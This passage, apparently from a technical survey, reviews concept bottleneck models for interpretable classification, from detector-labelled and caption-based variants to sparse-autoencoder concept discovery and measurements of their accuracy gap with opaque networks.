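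Yan and colleagues also report that 16 of their phrases outperformed CUB's full set of 312 human-labeled attributes, which scored 47.4%. That score is a weak baseline because it uses the crowdworkers' raw, noisy labels.

Using so few phrases makes individual explanations vaguer. A phrase about a bright red head has to cover every species with some red on it, and every phrase contributes to every decision because the final layer is dense.

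### A detector instead of CLIP

LaBo and LM4CV both depend on CLIP's scores, and CLIP returns a score for any phrase, including one that no photograph can show. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, give "loud music" as an example from the label-free CBM. Their own method takes its labels from Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary object detector. Given an image and some phrases, the detector draws a box around each region that matches a phrase and attaches a confidence to it. Training then goes as follows:

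1. A language model lists visual features for each class, as before.
2. For each training image, the detector looks only for the phrases on the list of that image's own class. Boxes need a confidence above 0.15 to count, and a phrase that gets no box in any image leaves the concept set.
3. Each image receives a row of labels, with 1 for every phrase that has a box and 0 for all other phrases in the concept set.
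4. A concept layer on top of the backbone learns to predict these labels, as a separate yes-or-no question for each concept. Some of the training images are crops of a single box, in which only that box's concept has the label 1.
5. With the concept layer frozen, GLM-SAGA fits a sparse final layer to the class labels.

In step 2, the class of an image determines which concepts it can have. If the list for the goldfinch includes "black wings" and the list for the crow doesn't, the detector never searches for black wings in a photograph of a crow, so the photograph gets a 0 for that concept. This avoids false boxes for phrases unrelated to the class, but it makes the concept labels depend on the class as well as the image, which is a source of leakage.

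Srivastava and colleagues checked the detector against the human labels in CUB. It found 97% of the concepts present, but only 72% of the concepts it reported were right. They argue that the false detections do little harm, since the images that most activate each concept unit look correct.

The resulting model needs few concepts per decision. With an average of five non-zero weights per class (a measure called NEC), it classified 75.8% of CUB images correctly, compared with 53.5% for a label-free CBM under the same limit and 76.7% for an ordinary network. The backbone had already learned to tell the bird species apart, so the concept layer had good features to start from.

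Five-concept explanations are also more complete for this model. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each class and counted how many predictions on CUB changed.

| Model | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| VLG-CBM, trained with five weights per class on average | 0.12% |
| Label-free CBM | 49% |
| LaBo | 81% |
| LM4CV | 98% |

VLG-CBM has an advantage here because its training already imposed nearly the same limit. For the other three, the table shows that the usual chart of top concepts leaves out much of what determines the answer. VLG-CBM also relies less on absent concepts. Explanations of the form "NOT a rosy breast" made up 0.6% of its top-five contributions on CUB, compared with 23% for the label-free CBM.

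### Classifying without training on the task

Every method described so far needs labelled training images, if only to fit the final layer. In *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025) present a method that needs only the class names. They built its bank of about 5 million concepts by extracting noun phrases from human-written captions in four large image datasets and filtering them much as Oikarinen and colleagues did.

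For each new image, the method retrieves the 2,048 phrases whose CLIP vectors lie closest to the image's vector f(x). It then tries to rebuild f(x) as a weighted sum of those phrase vectors, by solving

minimise over w: ‖f(x) − F w‖² + λ‖w‖₁

The columns of F are the 2,048 phrase vectors, and w holds their weights. As in a sparse final layer, most weights are zero, and the penalty tends to keep only one of several phrases with the same meaning. The method then predicts the class whose name lies closest to the rebuilt vector F w. A photograph of a leopard might be rebuilt as 0.4 × "big cat" + 0.3 × "black spots" + 0.1 × "rock" (invented weights), and that sum would lie closer to "leopard" than to "lion".

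The weights therefore vary from image to image, whereas an ordinary CBM has one fixed set for each class. This means a user can't see in advance which phrases the model uses to identify a leopard. The explanations are also longer than the published examples suggest. On ImageNet, about 82% of the weights were zero, which leaves about 370 phrases per image.

Averaged over 12 datasets, the method classified 54.3% of images correctly, compared with 53.7% for CLIP using class names directly. Yamaguchi and colleagues suspect that CLIP's image and text vectors occupy somewhat different regions of their shared space, and that rebuilding an image out of text moves its vector closer to those of the class names. The gain disappears with stronger models. With SigLIP, a later alternative to CLIP, the method lowered ImageNet accuracy from 82.3% to 81.7%. With a trained linear probe in place of the class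 names, the method scored 78.3%, while the probe alone scored 79.0%.

Matching CLIP's accuracy is less surprising than it looks, because a rebuilt vector close to the original will usually give the same prediction, whatever the phrases mean. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the phrases separately and found that their method's ten most heavily weighted phrases matched the images better than those of a label-free CBM (0.78 against 0.70). But a larger CLIP model scored the matches, and it may share the smaller model's mistakes.

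### Connecting an existing classifier to words

An organisation may want to understand a good image classifier it already has. Label-free CBM accepts any backbone, but Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that training it on CLIP's scores explains the classifier through CLIP's measure of similarity. This training could also import CLIP's flaws, such as its tendency to rely on text that appears in an image.

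They instead translate the classifier's features into the space of an ordinary sentence encoder, a model trained on text alone. The classifier and the encoder stay frozen, and only a small network between them learns. For each image, it outputs a vector f̃, which is compared with the encoded text "an image of a goldfish" and the equivalent for every other class. Training pushes the resulting class probabilities s towards the probabilities o that the original classifier gives:

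L = −Σ o_i log s_i

This step needs images but no labels, because o comes from the classifier. The network is given no concepts either, but it can still score the word "fins" because the sentence encoder places "fins" near "goldfish", and images of goldfish now lie close to both.

The final layer needs no training. The weight between a concept and a class is the similarity of their two text vectors, so the whole model is

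class totals = f̃ Cᵀ C Uᵀ

where C has one row per concept and U one row per class name. Leaving out CᵀC would give back the translated classifier without any concepts. The concepts affect the answer only through that product, so the closer it is to a multiple of the identity matrix, the less the bottleneck changes.

Sammani and colleagues used the 20,000 most common English words as concepts, after removing class names, their synonyms and their parent categories. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for three of the 40 classifiers they converted.

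| Classifier | Original | After translation | With concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.8% | 73.9% |
| DINOv2-B | 84.2% | 84.4% | 82.6% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 87.5% | 87.3% | 86.4% |

Translation lowers accuracy by almost nothing, and using the concepts lowers it by between one and two points. However, these results rely on thousands of words at once, with no sparse layer to reduce the number.

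The concept scores may reflect the class name rather than what the image shows, because the network has only learned to match class names. A goldfish with its fins hidden would probably still score high for "fins". Sammani and colleagues found errors that fit this suspicion. Images of the duck called a drake activated "Rihanna" and "lyric". Nothing in a photograph of a duck suggests Rihanna, so the association must have come through the name, which the sentence encoder links to the musician Drake. Similarly, the parrot called African grey activated "tanzania" and "purple". They note that such words made up only about 0.01% of the total score, and that the problem was much milder with a concept list written for ImageNet.

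### Captions instead of a concept list

The methods above all fix a vocabulary before they classify anything. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) instead has a vision-language model describe each image freely, and then classifies the description. For most datasets, a small version of Qwen3-VL writes five captions per image, prompted to describe attributes such as colour, shape and markings. A filter replaces class names and broader category names with a neutral term such as "the object". RoBERTa, a pretrained text model, then learns to predict the class from the captions, and the system averages its outputs over the five captions.

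The method identifies concepts only after training. It uses gradients to find phrases that seem to matter to the text classifier, erases each phrase from its caption, and measures how far the score of the correct class drops. It then clusters phrases with similar meanings, and the clusters with the largest total drop become the concepts of that class.

Cagliyan and colleagues call this design free of leakage by construction, because the classifier never receives pixels or image features. The design does remove the numerical scores through which ordinary CBMs can pass extra information. However, a vision-language model that recognises a species could still list its typical markings whether or not they are visible, and the filter would not remove them. RoBERTa is also an opaque network, so the decision is no longer a weighted sum that a reader can check.

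Adding phrases to the captions still works as a form of intervention. For the 20 CUB species that the model confused most often, Cagliyan and colleagues added the top concept of the correct species to each caption, and accuracy on those species rose from 41.7% to 55.5%. The phrases therefore influence the decision, but a real user would have to know which one to add.

They compare their accuracy only with other concept models. The linear probes of Yang and colleagues can serve as a rough opaque baseline, though they use a different foundation model. On photographs of food, captions gave 93.7% accuracy and the probe 93.2%. On birds, captions gave 76.9% and the probe 84.5%, and on flowers, captions gave 84.2% and the probe 99.5%. The gap on flowers may arise because captions omit the fine details that distinguish similar flowers.

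The extracted phrases can also serve as an ordinary concept list. When Cagliyan and colleagues used them in VLG-CBM instead of the language model's list, accuracy on CUB with five weights per class rose from 75.8% to 76.3%.

### Bottlenecks for text

Text classifiers can use the same design, with concepts such as "personal threats" or "irony or sarcasm", but there is much less work on them. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) applies the design to hate speech and replies to it, and reports only a handful of earlier proposals. It uses plain adjectives as concepts because a language model can judge whether they fit a text and people can easily check the result.

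The earlier methods differ mainly in which model scores the texts for each concept. In Text Bottleneck Models, GPT-4 finds the concepts and labels each text with them, and a linear layer predicts the class. This takes several GPT-4 queries per text, which limited the experiments to 250 texts from a dataset, according to *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024). That paper's method, CB-LLM, uses a chatbot only to propose concepts. A text embedding model encodes the concepts and texts as vectors and compares them, much as CLIP does for phrases and images. This allowed training on more than 500,000 texts, and the trained classifier can process new texts without querying an outside language model.

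The table sets these methods beside the original label-free CBM.

| Method | Who proposes the concepts | What scores them | What is trained | Foundation model needed at prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM (Oikarinen and colleagues) | GPT-3 | A layer that imitates CLIP | Concept layer, sparse final layer | Only if CLIP is the backbone |
| LaBo (Yang and colleagues) | GPT-3, then submodular selection | CLIP | Final weights | Yes, CLIP |
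| LM4CV (Yan and colleagues) | GPT-3, then a search guided by class labels | CLIP | Search vectors, final layer | Yes, CLIP |
| VLG-CBM (Srivastava and colleagues) | A language model, filtered by a detector | A layer that imitates the detector | Concept layer, sparse final layer | Only if CLIP is the backbone |
| Zero-shot CBM (Yamaguchi and colleagues) | Writers of image captions | CLIP and a regression for each image | Nothing | Yes, CLIP |
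| CLIP-free CBM (Sammani and colleagues) | A list of common English words | The classifier's translated features | Translation network | No, if the word vectors are stored |
| Caption Bottleneck Model (Cagliyan and colleagues) | Nobody in advance; phrases come from the captions | No scores; the classifier reads captions | Text classifier | Yes, a vision-language model |
| Text Bottleneck Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Linear final layer | Yes, GPT-4 |
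| CB-LLM (*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*) | ChatGPT | A text embedding model, during training | Concept layer, final layer | No outside language model |

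## Can the concepts be taken from the network first and named afterwards?

Phrases written in advance may not separate the classes, or the backbone's features may not hold enough information to score them. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, by De Santis, Tong and colleagues, reports that lists a language model wrote for photographs of skin lesions included "warm to the touch" and "medical report". A photograph can't show warmth, and the dataset contains no medical reports.

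Several research groups therefore look first for concepts that a trained network already uses and name them afterwards. De Santis and colleagues add that a network may have learned something people don't know yet. They cite work in which Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

### Rewriting features as a few active units

A single backbone feature is rarely a concept, because it often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network learns more concepts than it has features, and so represents each concept as a direction that involves many features at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions. It takes the backbone's feature vector a and computes

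h = ReLU(W_Eᵀ(a − b_D) + b_E)

â = W_Dᵀ h + b_D

The first line is the encoder. It turns the features into a list of unit activations h, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. The second line is the decoder, which adds up one fixed vector per active unit (the rows of W_D) to rebuild the features as â. The terms b_E and b_D are constants learned in training. Training minimises

loss = average over images of ‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁

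The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second penalises the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, much as the penalty in a sparse final layer does with weights.

In an invented example with two features and three units, the image has features a = (3, 4), b_D is zero and λ is 0.1.

| Unit | Encoder weights | Encoder constant | Sum before ReLU | Activation | Decoder vector |
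|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| B | (−2, 1) | 0 | −2 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.05 | 4.95 | 4.95 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Only C is active, and the reconstruction is 4.95 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.97, 3.96). The squared error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.1 × 4.95 = 0.495, so the loss is about 0.50. Setting A to 3 and B to 4 would reconstruct the features exactly, but the penalty, and therefore the loss, would be 0.7. The training objective therefore favours one unit that fits the image over a combination of two, even if using one leaves a small error.

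Each unit learned with this loss is a direction that helps to rebuild the features using few active units. The loss does not measure whether a person would recognise that direction as a concept, so this has to be checked separately.

### Naming a unit after the nearest word

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on CLIP's image features. For one version of CLIP, the SAE expands 512 features into 4,096 units. They trained it on CC3M, a general collection of captioned web images, then froze it.

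A unit's decoder vector d_j lies in the space that CLIP's images and texts share. This makes naming simple:

name of unit j = the word t with the highest cos(d_j, E_T(t))

where E_T is CLIP's text encoder. The unit activations serve as concept scores, and a sparse linear layer predicts the class from them. Unlike in the label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues, nobody trains the unit to suit its name.

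The SAE doesn't depend on the task, so the same one can serve ImageNet, Places365 and CIFAR with a new final layer for each. Mahajan (2026) attributes the method's efficiency to this in *Discover-then-name*, a short summary of the method. The concepts range from colours such as "maroon" to "conversation". Rao and colleagues judge from example images that the names fit well, but De Santis and colleagues show a melanoma for which the top concept is "magnesium".

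Like the text version of the post-hoc CBM, the method only works with a backbone such as CLIP. The pool of concepts is also generic. An SAE trained on everyday web images is unlikely to have units for the differences between two kinds of sparrow. When each decision uses only a few concepts, the method's accuracy falls well below that of the other methods here.

### Choosing concepts separately for each image

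Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, work with ordinary image networks and do without text altogether. Their method, UCBM, collects the features of many images in a matrix A, with one row per image, and looks for two smaller matrices that minimise

‖A − UC‖²

Each row of C is a concept vector, and U gives how much of each concept every image contains. UCBM allows no negative entries, which makes this a non-negative matrix factorisation. SAEs, principal component analysis and K-means clustering solve the same problem under different constraints, so any of them could replace the factorisation. An image's concept score is the cosine similarity between its features and the concept vector.

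As a check, Schrodi and colleagues edited a saw blade out of a photograph. The matching concept's score fell from about 0.5 to about 0.25, so the concept responds to the blade, but something else in the picture still activates it.

UCBM also addresses a weakness of sparse final layers. Such a layer limits the concepts per class, but a thousand classes together still use nearly the whole list. Scores are almost never exactly zero, either. In a label-free CBM for ImageNet, an average of 4,238 concepts therefore affect the total of at least one class for any given image. UCBM inserts a selection step before the final layer:

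selected scores = TopK(scores − o)

Here o holds one learned offset per concept, and TopK keeps the k highest values and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2 and no offsets, scores of 0.60, 0.34, 0.20 and 0.01 become 0.60, 0.34, 0 and 0. On ImageNet, this left 42 of 3,000 concepts active per image and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. Early versions relied too heavily on a single concept, so Schrodi and colleagues also switch off random concepts during training, which spreads the decision over more of them.

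The concepts have no names, so a user has to look at the image crops that activate each one most and work out what the crops have in common. Schrodi and colleagues had GPT-4o write descriptions. Most were good, but many were poor, especially for abstract concepts and those not tied to an object. They corrected the poor descriptions by hand where they needed text.

In a user study, people strongly preferred UCBM's explanations to those of a label-free CBM. To make the comparison fair, the researchers used another vision-language model to put both kinds of concept into the same form. UCBM and the label-free CBM differ both in where their concepts come from and in whether they select concepts per image, so the study doesn't show which difference led to the preference.

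### Mechanistic CBM: using the units to write a labelled dataset

De Santis and colleagues use SAE units to choose which concepts to include in their Mechanistic CBM and which images to label. They then train a new concept layer on those labels instead of using the SAE units as the concept layer.

They first train an SAE on the features of a network that already performs the task. Many units turn out to be dead, meaning that they never activate, or nearly so. To decide how many rare units to prune, they measure how well the original network classifies when it receives reconstructed features:

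recovered loss = 1 − (L(â) − L(a)) / (L(0) − L(a))

L(a) is the network's loss with its true features, L(â) with the reconstruction and L(0) with all features set to zero. If these were 1.0, 1.1 and 6.0, the SAE would recover 98% of the loss. Pruning removes the units that activate on the fewest images, and stops before the recovered percentage drops by more than about one point. After pruning, the reconstructions kept between 96.6% and 98.4% of the original accuracy on the three datasets, so at this stage the pool still holds most of the information the network uses.

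GPT-4.1 then names each remaining unit. It receives 10 images that activate the unit strongly, with the responsible region highlighted, and 10 that don't activate it. Half of the second group is random, and the other half is the images most similar to the activating ones, which pushes the model towards a specific description. For example, if the unit responds to birds with a black mask across the eyes, similar birds without the mask show that "grey bird" is too broad. The prompt forbids class names, and the system repeats the request if GPT-4.1 uses one.

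The method then merges near-duplicate names, much as the label-free CBM filters its phrases, but only above a similarity of 0.98.

Next, GPT-4.1 labels about 1,000 images for each concept. Up to 500 are chosen from those that activate the unit most strongly. An equal number don't activate it, and again half of those are close lookalikes. Both groups are spread across the classes so that a concept doesn't stand in for one class. GPT-4.1 receives 25 images at a time in a 5-by-5 grid and marks the concept as present or absent in each. A second grid, with the unit's 25 most activating images, illustrates what the name means.

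The SAE saves the most work at this step. A concept such as a blue-white veil on a lesion may be rare, so random sampling would produce almost no positive examples, but the unit's activations show which images to check. By comparison, De Santis and colleagues estimate that running VLG-CBM's detector over all of ImageNet for every concept would take around 300 days on one graphics processor.

Most pairs of image and concept remain unlabelled, so the loss skips them:

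L = (1/|Ω|) Σ BCE(predicted, label), summed over the labelled pairs Ω

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. The loss has one term for each image-concept pair that GPT-4.1 annotated, so images it never annotated contribute nothing. The final layer is sparse and is fitted with GLM-SAGA, as before.

Naming a concept costs about 2 cents and takes 10 to 20 seconds. Labelling one costs about 14 cents and takes about two minutes. The last row of the table shows the labelling price multiplied by the number of concepts.

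| | CUB (birds) | ISIC2018 (skin lesions) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone features | 512 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| SAE units | 512 | 512 | 8,192 |
| Average units active per image | 7.7 | 17.1 | 39.2 |
| Concepts after pruning and merging | 278 | 73 | 2,648 |
| Cost of labelling | $39 | $10 | $371 |

Cost is also the reason for labelling images in grids. Labelling ImageNet one image at a time would cost $9,250 and take months. In a test on CUB, GPT-4.1 agreed with 69.5% of the human labels when it saw grids and 74.0% when it saw one image at a time. Those labels are noisy, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone.

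The open-weight model InternVL3.5 can name the concepts instead of GPT-4.1, but its names are vaguer and more alike. More of them merge, leaving 1,768 concepts for ImageNet instead of 2,648, and accuracy with short explanations drops sharply.

### Why retrain when the units already exist?

The SAE units already produce scores, and a final layer could use them directly, as in *Discover-then-Name*. De Santis and colleagues decided against this because a unit's name is only a hypothesis about what the unit does, and it is hard to test. If GPT-4.1 names a unit "black mask across eyes" but the unit really responds to any dark patch on the head, every explanation that mentions the mask is slightly false. Training a new unit on images labelled for black masks brings its responses closer to what the name describes.

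The drawback is a looser connection to the original network, because the new unit follows GPT-4.1's interpretation of the phrase even if the old unit detected something else. One of the paper's tests suggests that GPT-4.1 relies much more on the phrase than on the reference images. When De Santis and colleagues replaced 5 of the 25 reference images with images of a different concept, GPT-4.1 wrongly marked images of that concept only slightly more often than ordinary negatives (23.2% against 19.8%, not a significant difference). This is reassuring about labelling errors, but it also means that when a name misses part of what the unit detects, the reference images will probably not supply the missing part.

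A Mechanistic CBM is a new classifier built from concepts found in a network. Its explanations describe the new classifier, so using them to understand how the original network decides requires more caution.

### AnyBottle: adding one concept at a time

A pool of thousands of units is too large for a person to read, and most tasks need far fewer. *AnyBottle*, by Stammer, Rao and colleagues, starts with an empty concept set, adds units until the classifier performs about as well as an opaque one, and only then names them.

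The opaque model, called the teacher, is a small two-layer network trained on the frozen backbone's features. For images, the pool consists of the 8,192 units of an SAE that processes each image patch separately. A unit's score for the whole image is its highest activation in any patch. The student is a linear classifier on the units chosen so far.

Each round begins by asking how much of the teacher's output the chosen units already explain. Let Y hold the teacher's outputs for all N images, and let C hold the scores of the chosen units plus a column of ones. The method fits C to Y by least squares and keeps what is left over:

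R = Y − CŴ

It then takes the images with the largest leftovers (200 in the vision experiments) and compares the patches that matter to the teacher with those that matter to the student. Patches that only the teacher relies on are blind spots. Units that are strongly active in the blind spots of several images go onto a shortlist of up to 30, and each unit on it receives the score

s_j = ‖c_jᵀ R‖ / (‖c_j‖ + ε)

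where c_j lists the unit's scores on all images and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The unit with the highest score joins the concept set.

Suppose there are four images and one class, and the residual is R = (2, −1, −1, 0). The numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Scores on the four images | c_j · R | ‖c_j‖ | s_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active on the first image only | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
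| Strongly active on the first and last | (3, 0, 0, 3) | 6 | 4.24 | 1.41 |
| Active everywhere | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The first candidate is chosen because it is active exactly where the student falls short. Dividing by the length of c_j keeps the second from being chosen just because it is strongly active. In a run on ten easy ImageNet classes, round 11 added a unit for toothed chains, which helped classify chainsaws, and round 15 added one for small spheres, which helped classify golf balls.

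The student trains again after each addition. The search ends when the student comes close enough to the teacher on validation images, when progress stalls, when no useful candidate remains, or after a fixed number of rounds.

A final round of training, called nested dropout, makes use of the order in which the concepts were discovered. Each step picks a random length l and sets every concept after the l-th to zero, so the classifier learns to work with the first 5 concepts, the first 20 or all of them. At prediction time it can take in concepts one by one and stop once it is confident. It used two active concepts to pass 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95% on a difficult photograph of a polar bear.

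Because few units are left, each can be named thoroughly. Stammer and colleagues use MAIA, an AI agent that can generate a picture, change its colour or texture, and measure whether the unit still responds. These experiments can distinguish a unit for red things from a unit for round things, which a list of the images that activate it most may not. The agent can take up to 25 rounds per unit, which is feasible for 37 concepts but impractical for 8,192. They still recommend that a person check the names.

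### What the selection contributes

Stammer and colleagues removed parts of the selection procedure one after another and averaged the results over six image datasets. Consistency measures the similarity between the image regions that most activate a concept. The gap is the student's balanced accuracy minus the teacher's.

| Selection | Concepts | Consistency | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 145 | 0.362 | −0.4 |
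| Without prefiltering of candidates | 166 | 0.345 | −0.9 |
| Also without the search in blind spots | 191 | 0.314 | −1.3 |
| Random selection | 231 | 0.272 | −2.1 |

The separate results for each dataset show that nearly all of the accuracy benefit comes from the skin-lesion set, although every part of the procedure seems to help on every measure. On that set, random selection falls 11.7 points short of the teacher, and the full procedure falls 2.2 points short. Averaged over the other five datasets, the gap is about 0.1 points either way. Careful selection still gives a shorter and more coherent list there, with about 85 concepts on average instead of 192. That matters for people who have to read the list, but the results also mean that, on easier tasks, a couple of hundred units chosen at random from a good pool can match the teacher.

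The pool itself matters more on unusual images. The SAE learned from general web images, and Stammer and colleagues fine-tune it for each task so that the teacher makes the same predictions from reconstructed features as from the original ones. Without this step, the skin-lesion model fell 12.4 points short instead of 2.2. On flowers, fine-tuning cut the number of concepts from 404 to 166. On dog breeds, it made little difference.

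The procedure also depends on the teacher. If the teacher relies on a shortcut, such as a ruler next to a melanoma, the selection will favour a unit for rulers. An inaccurate teacher also guides the selection poorly. In one test on sentences from medical abstracts, the teacher was a small language model with no training on the task, and it got 28% right. AnyBottle did better than its teacher, at 44%, because its final layer learns from the true labels, but a linear layer on all the SAE units reached 71%.

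### Putting words back in

Two further methods combine discovery with written concepts. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) use SAE units on CLIP only to find candidate concepts. A vision-language model describes the top images of each unit, and a language model turns the descriptions into phrases and rejects those that aren't visible, don't distinguish the classes or merely describe the background. A greedy search keeps the phrases whose text vectors together best rebuild the image vectors. The method then rebuilds each image vector from the phrase vectors and classifies the result, as in the zero-shot CBM of Yamaguchi and colleagues.

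The idea behind this approach is that concepts work better when they come from the network that will use them. The design allows a direct test of this by changing only the source of the phrases, and two results support the idea. Phrases drawn from the images gave higher accuracy than phrases a language model wrote from class names, averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB. Accuracy also fell when the phrases came from a different image encoder than the one doing the classifying.

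In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 65,536 units on CLIP's features for ImageNet. For each unit, they measured how well a word describes it and whether setting it to a high value makes a vision-language model mention that word. They found that 19% of the units were above average on both counts. Because the cut-offs are averages, the other 81% aren't necessarily useless. If the two properties were unrelated, about 17% of units would be above average on both, so a unit that is easy to describe is hardly more likely than others to control the output.

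The coverage result is more worrying for anyone who needs particular concepts. Although the SAE was large and trained on ImageNet, it had no unit for 27% to 45% of the entries in two concept lists written for that dataset. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore delete the weakest units, keep about 30,000, and train new ones for the missing entries using CLIP's scores and the "cos cubed" measure from the label-free CBM. They built the modified SAE to steer models that generate text and images, but the same method could be used for a classifier.

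### What one gives up

The methods differ most in what finally produces a concept score, and this determines what a name in an explanation refers to.

| Method | Source of the concepts | Who names them | What produces the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Discover-then-Name* | SAE on CLIP | Nearest word in CLIP's space | The SAE unit |
| UCBM (Schrodi and colleagues) | Matrix factorisation | Nobody; users see image crops | Similarity to the discovered vector |
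| Mechanistic CBM (De Santis and colleagues) | SAE on the task's own network | GPT-4.1 | A new layer trained on GPT-4.1's labels |
| *AnyBottle* | SAE, selected with a teacher | An AI agent | The SAE unit |
| *Concepts from Representations* (Gong and colleagues) | SAE on CLIP | Language models | A weighted sum of phrase vectors |

Starting from the network avoids concepts the backbone can't detect, and the choice of concepts doesn't depend on what a language model knows about each class. The resulting names can also describe the image well. For a photograph of a great grey shrike, the Mechanistic CBM's largest contribution came from "black mask across eyes", while a version of VLG-CBM relied on "NOT red shoulders" and "NOT large black spider".

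In exchange, the user loses control over the vocabulary. A dermatologist who writes the list knows that it contains the signs colleagues look for, but discovery does not guarantee this. Concepts taken from the network also include spurious patterns it has learned, along with useful ones. Discovery takes more setup too. De Santis and colleagues found no single SAE configuration that worked across their datasets, and had to inspect units by hand to judge whether each SAE was good enough. A discovered unit already detects something, but the user has to work out what it means, whereas a written concept has an intended meaning and the user has to check whether the model detects it.

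## How large is the accuracy gap with opaque networks?

On ImageNet alone, concept bottleneck models (CBMs) trail opaque models by anywhere from zero to more than 15 percentage points in published results. Much of that variation comes from which opaque model is used for comparison and how many concepts each decision may use, two choices that have little to do with the method.

### Three opaque models to compare with

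The least demanding baseline is a linear probe, or another small classifier, trained on the CBM's own frozen features. The gap then measures how much accuracy the CBM loses by predicting through concepts.

A stricter comparison is with the same architecture trained in full on the task. This measures how much accuracy someone loses by replacing an ordinary network with a CBM. If the backbone has already learned the task, as a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has, this is the same as the previous comparison, because the network's last layer is a linear classifier on the backbone's features. With a CLIP backbone, the two comparisons differ because full training also changes the features.

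The strictest comparison is with the best opaque model available today, whatever its size or design. The highest accuracy keeps rising, but a lower bound is enough here. The ConvNeXtV2-B network that Sammani and colleagues converted in 2025 scores 87.5% on ImageNet, so the best current model scores at least that. For the bird photographs of CUB, the linear probe of Yang and colleagues gives a looser lower bound of 84.5%.

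The table applies these comparisons to three concept models on ImageNet.

| Concept model | Accuracy | Opaque model on the same backbone | Gap to that model | Gap to an 87.5% network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM (Oikarinen and colleagues) | 71.95% | 76.13% | 4.2 | 15.6 |
| Mechanistic CBM (De Santis and colleagues) | 72.18% | 76.15% | 4.0 | 15.3 |
| CLIP-free CBM (Sammani and colleagues) | 86.4% | 87.5% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

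The last column mostly reflects the age of the backbone. Even without concepts, a ResNet-50 is more than ten points behind ConvNeXtV2-B. The rows also differ in how many concepts they use: about five per decision for the Mechanistic CBM, about 30 per class for the label-free CBM, and thousands of words at once for the CLIP-free one.

### The 2023 figures, split in two

As a control in their original results, Oikarinen and colleagues also trained a sparse final layer directly on the backbone's unnamed features, with the same 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class as the label-free CBM. The accuracy difference between the opaque network and this control is the part of the gap that comes with sparsity, and the difference between the control and the label-free CBM is the part that comes with concepts.

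| Dataset | Opaque | Sparse layer on raw features | Label-free CBM | Lost with sparsity | Lost with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.35% | 71.95% | 1.78 | 2.40 |
| CUB | 76.70% | 75.96% | 74.31% | 0.74 | 1.65 |
| Places365 | 48.56% | 38.46% | 43.68% | 10.10 | −5.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.10% | 58.34% | 65.13% | 11.76 | −6.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.80% | 82.96% | 86.40% | 5.84 | −3.44 |

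Sparsity accounts for less than half of the 4.2-point gap on ImageNet. Oikarinen and colleagues judged the CBM's accuracy comparable to that of the sparse network and concluded that the concept layer does not reduce accuracy. That conclusion is generous for ImageNet and CUB, where the CBM is 2.40 and 1.65 points less accurate than the sparse network. The standard deviation of the CBM's accuracy over three training runs was 0.05 points on ImageNet and 0.29 on CUB, much smaller than these differences.

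On the other three datasets the concept model beats the sparse layer on raw features, so the last column is negative. Each concept score is a weighted sum of all the backbone's features, so 30 concepts can draw on every feature, while a sparse layer on raw features uses only about 30 of them. The concept model's advantage therefore doesn't show that naming concepts adds information. The ImageNet and CUB backbones had already learned their datasets' classes, which probably explains why a few of their raw features are enough for good accuracy. The CIFAR and Places365 backbones had learned something else, so the useful information there is likely spread over many features.

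The split is therefore only a rough guide to how much accuracy a model loses by using concepts. The opaque column also mixes fully trained networks, for ImageNet and CUB, with probes on CLIP's features, for CIFAR. The Places365 figure presumably comes from a probe too, since its backbone was trained on ImageNet, and a network trained on Places365 from start to finish would probably score higher.

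### Counting the concepts behind a decision

A limit of 25 to 35 weights per class was one team's choice. Other teams chose differently, and more weights usually mean higher accuracy, so their results were hard to compare. Srivastava and colleagues proposed reporting accuracy at a fixed number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

NEC = (1/C) Σ_i Σ_j 1[(W_F)_ij ≠ 0]

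C is the number of classes, and (W_F)_ij is the weight of concept j for class i. The bracket is 1 if the weight is non-zero and 0 otherwise. A model with three classes that use 3, 5 and 7 concepts has an NEC of 5.

Srivastava and colleagues chose an NEC of 5 as their main setting because a user can easily inspect that many concepts. GLM-SAGA produces a series of models, and they take the one with the NEC closest to 5 and remove its smallest weights to reach the target. They also report accuracy averaged across NEC values of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

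The label-free CBM falls much further behind the opaque network when it is limited to an average of five concepts per class (NEC 5). With about 30 weights per class, it trailed by 4.2 points on ImageNet and 2.4 on CUB. At NEC 5, Srivastava and colleagues measured accuracies of 60.30% and 53.51% on the same types of backbone, which makes the gaps about 16 and 23 points. The accuracy reported in 2023 therefore does not apply to the more readable model that uses only five concepts.

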